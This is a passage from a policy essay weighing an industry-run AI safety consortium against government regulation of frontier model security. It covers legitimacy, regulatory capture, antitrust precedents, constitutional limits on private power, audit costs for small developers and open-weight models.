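| Do those affected have a say? | Only members, unless the charter gives outsiders votes | Members draft the rules, and the public can comment | Voters choose the government, but people abroad have no vote |
| Is the procedure open and fair? | As open as its charter makes it | Usually, with published drafts and appeals to an agency | Usually, but security work is often secret |
| Do the results serve them? | Mainly where members harm one another | Yes, if the agency uses its powers | Yes, if the agency has the money and skill |

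A consortium has the most trouble with the first test. In the earlier worked example, outsiders bear nine-tenths of the loss from a breach, yet they would have no vote in a body run only by developers. A charter could reserve most of the seats for people without ties to the industry, as FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator, does on its board. The founders shouldn't choose these people, because they may pick friendly ones. Universities, insurers and consumer groups could nominate them instead.

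A government agency has a stronger claim to set the rules in its own country. Lawfare reports that 80% of American adults want the government to regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. But an American agency doesn't answer to a hospital in Kenya that loses its records to a stolen American model. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan notes.

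### Why let the industry write the rules?

Developers know their own systems best, and conventional regulation is slow. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* accepts that these were once reasonable grounds for letting developers lead. An engineer can estimate how much an isolated network would cost and how far it would lower the chance of theft. But how much of the remaining risk the public should bear is a political choice, and technical knowledge gives the engineer no special right to make it.

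A consortium can also change a rule at its next meeting, while the electricity regulator took more than six years to close a known gap. However, members can weaken a rule just as quickly. Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Digital fairness AI self regulation and the limits of voluntary safety framework* describes how Google revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, two months before it released Gemini 3 Pro. The campaign group argues that under the previous version, the model's hacking ability might have reached the threshold for extra safeguards. Google had changed both the definition of the threshold and the tests. The new versions may have been better, but an outsider can't easily tell, and the company that wrote the threshold and ran the tests also wanted to sell the model.

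Companies may follow rules more carefully if they helped to write them, but the chemical companies in Responsible Care wrote their own codes and cut their emissions no faster than companies outside the programme.

The best argument for private rules may be that they can apply across borders. A contract can cover a developer's data centres in every country, much as the payment card standard applies to shops worldwide, whereas American inspectors have no right to enter a data centre in Norway. But the contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a Chinese developer has little reason to join a body that three American rivals founded.

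Private bodies also tend to withhold unfavorable findings. INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, keeps its grades from the public, while FINRA lets anyone look up a broker's disciplinary record online for free. A certifier has a real security reason to keep some findings secret, but a member could cite the same reason to hide a finding that is merely embarrassing. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of the leading developers by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that the developers' published frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

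### What Gates and Clegg object to

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, objects to self-regulation because the danger is so great. "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented?" he asked in an August interview with The New York Times. "No, thanks!" The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran the interview, as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He wants mandatory reviews of any AI system that someone could use to create a pandemic. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports that he also favours an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation.

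Gates conceded that he might be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and Microsoft's record of abusing its monopoly. His argument is strongest for models that could help make weapons, because AI companies could never compensate the victims, and much weaker for models that can do little more than summarise emails.

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs until early 2025 and now a technology investor, worries more about public consent. *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework* (Constantin, 2026) reports his prediction that a backlash already visible in cancelled data centres will get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody. Clegg doesn't think these standards have to include testing before release. He rejects self-policing even though he doesn't expect AI to cause a catastrophe. A month later, he called such warnings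 "apocalyptic hyperbole" (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are ‘apocalyptic hyperbole’, says Sir Nick Clegg*).

He is also critical of some laws. He called the EU's AI Act "a dog's dinner" because lawmakers had added rules on generative AI to a bill that predated ChatGPT.

Bill Gates exaggerated when he told NBC in September that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough" (Reuters (2026), in *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation*). Two days later, President Trump announced the voluntary White House accord and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also said, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Mark Zuckerberg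 of Meta has argued that AI companies already have enough responsibility and incentive to build safe technology.

The companies planning SAFA don't defend self-policing so firmly. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted independent testing and an American-led body, though they disagreed about Washington's role. When he signed the accord, Amodei said the way to address AI's "very real risks" was "still under discussion". The accord allows that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

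Their best reply to Gates and Clegg is therefore that a private body is a first step. The electricity utilities later asked Congress for a binding law, but the same industry's voluntary plan for coal ash helped delay regulation until a dam failed. According to Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, every binding review of AI that Washington had proposed had become voluntary by early September 2026. SAFA's founders could make their intentions more believable by writing them into its charter. For example, the charter could transfer most of the votes to outsiders after three years if no government agency had agreed to supervise SAFA by then.

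Some of SAFA's critics run companies that it might one day judge. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Zuckerberg each met Trump and warned that the supervised body Hassabis had proposed would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 정 (2026) in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. Musk had welcomed the same proposal in July. All three men have money at stake, but they have a point about who gets a say, and it applies more strongly to SAFA, which would have the same three companies as founders and no supervisor.

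### Governments can fail the same tests

Industry can also capture a regulator, so that it serves the companies it oversees. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to win contests over policy. In the worked example, proper security costs the developer a net $468 million and saves other people $1,946 million, which is less than $6 for each of 340 million Americans. The developer can afford a large team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone else has enough at stake to attend a hearing.

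Companies can shape a law before a regulator exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a blueprint that a frontier developer published in June, while the federal government was looking for an approach. Under the blueprint, Congress would write the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states. Those laws mostly let a developer choose its own level of security, so the plan could lock in that weakness nationwide.

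The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei takes as his model, shows how capture can happen. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the agency's weak oversight. In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating such work. An AI agency short of engineers would be tempted to rely similarly on developers' staff.

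*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, which proposes a federally supervised industry body, points out that capture threatens every arrangement, including the present one. Technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and the essay argues that a supervised body would replace this with a formal public process. That is optimistic, since a company could sit on the body's committees and still lobby the agency that supervises the body. But published drafts and votes would make some of the company's influence visible.

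Politicians can misuse enforcement too. The Defense Department cut off Anthropic in a dispute unrelated to how well it protected its models. In February 2025 an executive order told even independent agencies, such as the SEC, which supervises FINRA, to submit their important rules to the White House for review. An agency gets part of its authority from elected control, but that control also lets a president go easy on a friendly company. Fixed criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal to a court make favouritism harder.

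Those safeguards work only if people can see the criteria. The White House kept its framework for testing models' hacking abilities secret. Britain's AI Security Institute has been more open. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes methods and findings through its open-source platform, Inspect, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. A security agency would need to keep the details of its staged attacks secret, but it could publish the level of protection it requires.

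The British institute also shows that a government can hire people who understand frontier models, though hiring them is harder on ordinary civil service pay. The essay on financial regulation suggests using industry fees to pay market wages, which an agency could also do if Congress let it collect fees.

### When does a shared standard become a boycott?

American competition law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually allow rivals to write a common standard, because it can help customers compare products. The rivals risk breaking the law when they rig the standard or use it together to shut someone out.

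In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) liable for a rigged interpretation of its boiler code, even though the men who rigged it had acted to help Hydrolevel's dominant rival and not the society. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the rival was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the code. He helped draft a question to the society, and the committee's chairman prepared a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The rival's salesmen then showed the reply to customers. SAFA could face the same liability if a Google employee on one of its committees slanted an interpretation against a competitor.

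In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a private association was considering whether its electrical code should allow plastic pipes for wiring. Steel pipe makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. They had kept to the association's rules, and they argued that they were only trying to influence governments, which often adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court held that this didn't protect them from a competition lawsuit. A body can't rely on following its own procedure if the procedure lets companies vote to keep a rival's product off the market.

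Refusing to deal with uncertified firms is riskier still. In 1961 the Supreme Court let a heater manufacturer, Radiant Burners, sue a gas industry association that had refused its heater a seal of approval. Radiant alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests and that gas companies wouldn't supply gas to heaters without the seal. Computing power is as necessary to an AI developer as gas is to a heater. If Amazon, Microsoft and Google jointly agreed to refuse it to uncertified developers, they would risk a similar lawsuit.

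The courts have since become more willing to weigh the benefits of such arrangements. In 1985 the Supreme Court said that a group's refusal to deal with someone isn't automatically illegal unless, for example, the group has market power or controls something competitors need. The big cloud providers might well meet that description. It would be legally safer for SAFA to publish who had passed and for each provider to decide separately how to respond.

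A good cause doesn't necessarily excuse an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. A court could respond the same way to developers who agreed to delay their models if their only defence was that racing is unsafe.

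Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must weigh the benefits of a qualifying body's standards work against the harm, rather than treat the work as automatically illegal. If the body notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission in time, it also pays only actual damages when it loses, rather than triple damages. The act covers using a standard in certification as well as writing it.

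But it protects only the body, so the companies taking part can still owe triple damages. To qualify, the body needs openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. A closed board of three developers would probably fail the balance requirement, so giving outsiders a real share of the votes would improve SAFA's legal position as well as its legitimacy. OpenAI's policy chief was probably right that the companies could discuss a standard without an exemption from competition law, but that doesn't mean they could jointly punish non-members without one.

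### How much public power can a private body hold?

Congress could make a certificate compulsory and shield the certifier from many competition lawsuits, but the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for other companies. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a federal agency could approve, change or reject them.

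*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested the same principle on punishment. FINRA accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of repeatedly violating an earlier order and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC, which oversees FINRA, could review it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out. The court thought Alpine would probably win on this point, because expulsion could destroy the firm before any government official had looked at the decision.

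The court let FINRA continue the proceedings and didn't decide whether FINRA's whole structure was constitutional. One of the three judges would have stopped them altogether. In June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal, which left the preliminary ruling in place while the lawsuit returned to the trial court.

Later that month the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company calculates how much carriers should pay. The Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision, so the company's role is only advisory. Together these cases suggest that Congress could let an AI industry body draft standards, run audits and recommend penalties, as long as an agency could overrule it before a serious penalty took effect.

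Waiting for that review would slow the response to an urgent weakness. Congress could address this by letting the agency itself suspend a developer immediately, subject to a prompt hearing. SAFA wouldn't face this constitutional problem as long as its powers came only from contracts, but it would have weaker penalties and more exposure to competition lawsuits.

### Would certification shut out small developers?

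An audit costs a small company almost as much as it costs a large one. At the earlier estimate of $10 million a year, an audit would take 0.1% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million.

Fixed costs like these can help the biggest companies. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15% in the short run after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The supplier market became more concentrated, and Google strengthened its position relative to smaller rivals.

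A certifier can solve much of this problem by charging developers in proportion to their revenue. Suppose it audits four developers with revenue of $10 billion each and one with revenue of $50 million, at a total cost of $50 million. The small developer would owe about $62,000 and the others about $12.5 million each. The large developers may object to subsidising a competitor, but they benefit if nobody can steal a dangerous model from it.

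Paying for the defences is harder. A small company with a dangerous model needs the same protection as a large one, because the model is just as useful to a thief. Exempting small companies would therefore leave thieves an obvious target. A better rule would exempt models that add little to what anyone can already download, and let small developers rent space in a certified data centre instead of building their own. They would still have to vet their staff and control access, but they could share the cost of guards, shielding and specialised hardware.

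### What about models that anyone can download?

Lower fees don't help a developer if a rule is impossible to meet. Some security rules make no sense once a developer has published a model's weights.

| Rule | Developer that keeps its weights secret | Developer that publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Prevent theft and tampering before release | Can comply | Can comply |
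| Stop outsiders copying the weights after release | Can comply | Can't comply |
| Cut off every abusive user | Can largely comply | Can't comply, except on its own servers |
| Withdraw the model if it proves dangerous | Can comply, unless someone has stolen it | Can't comply |

A standard that required SL3 for every model with a certain hacking ability would therefore forbid anyone to publish the weights of such a model. That might be wise for the most dangerous models, but publishing weights also has benefits. Independent researchers can examine the model, and a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone.

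In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models broadly (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Nvidia has a commercial reason to want many companies running models on its chips. SAFA's three founders have the opposite interest. Although Google and OpenAI have published some weaker models, all three founders sell access to stronger models whose weights they keep secret, and a free rival can take customers away.

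If closed-weight developers wrote a security standard that no open-weight model could meet, they would look much like the steel makers who voted against plastic pipes, a competing product. An industry body could reasonably decide how developers should guard the weights they keep secret. But a government should decide whether to ban the publication of weights above some level of danger, after hearing from both kinds of developer and from the people the decision would affect.
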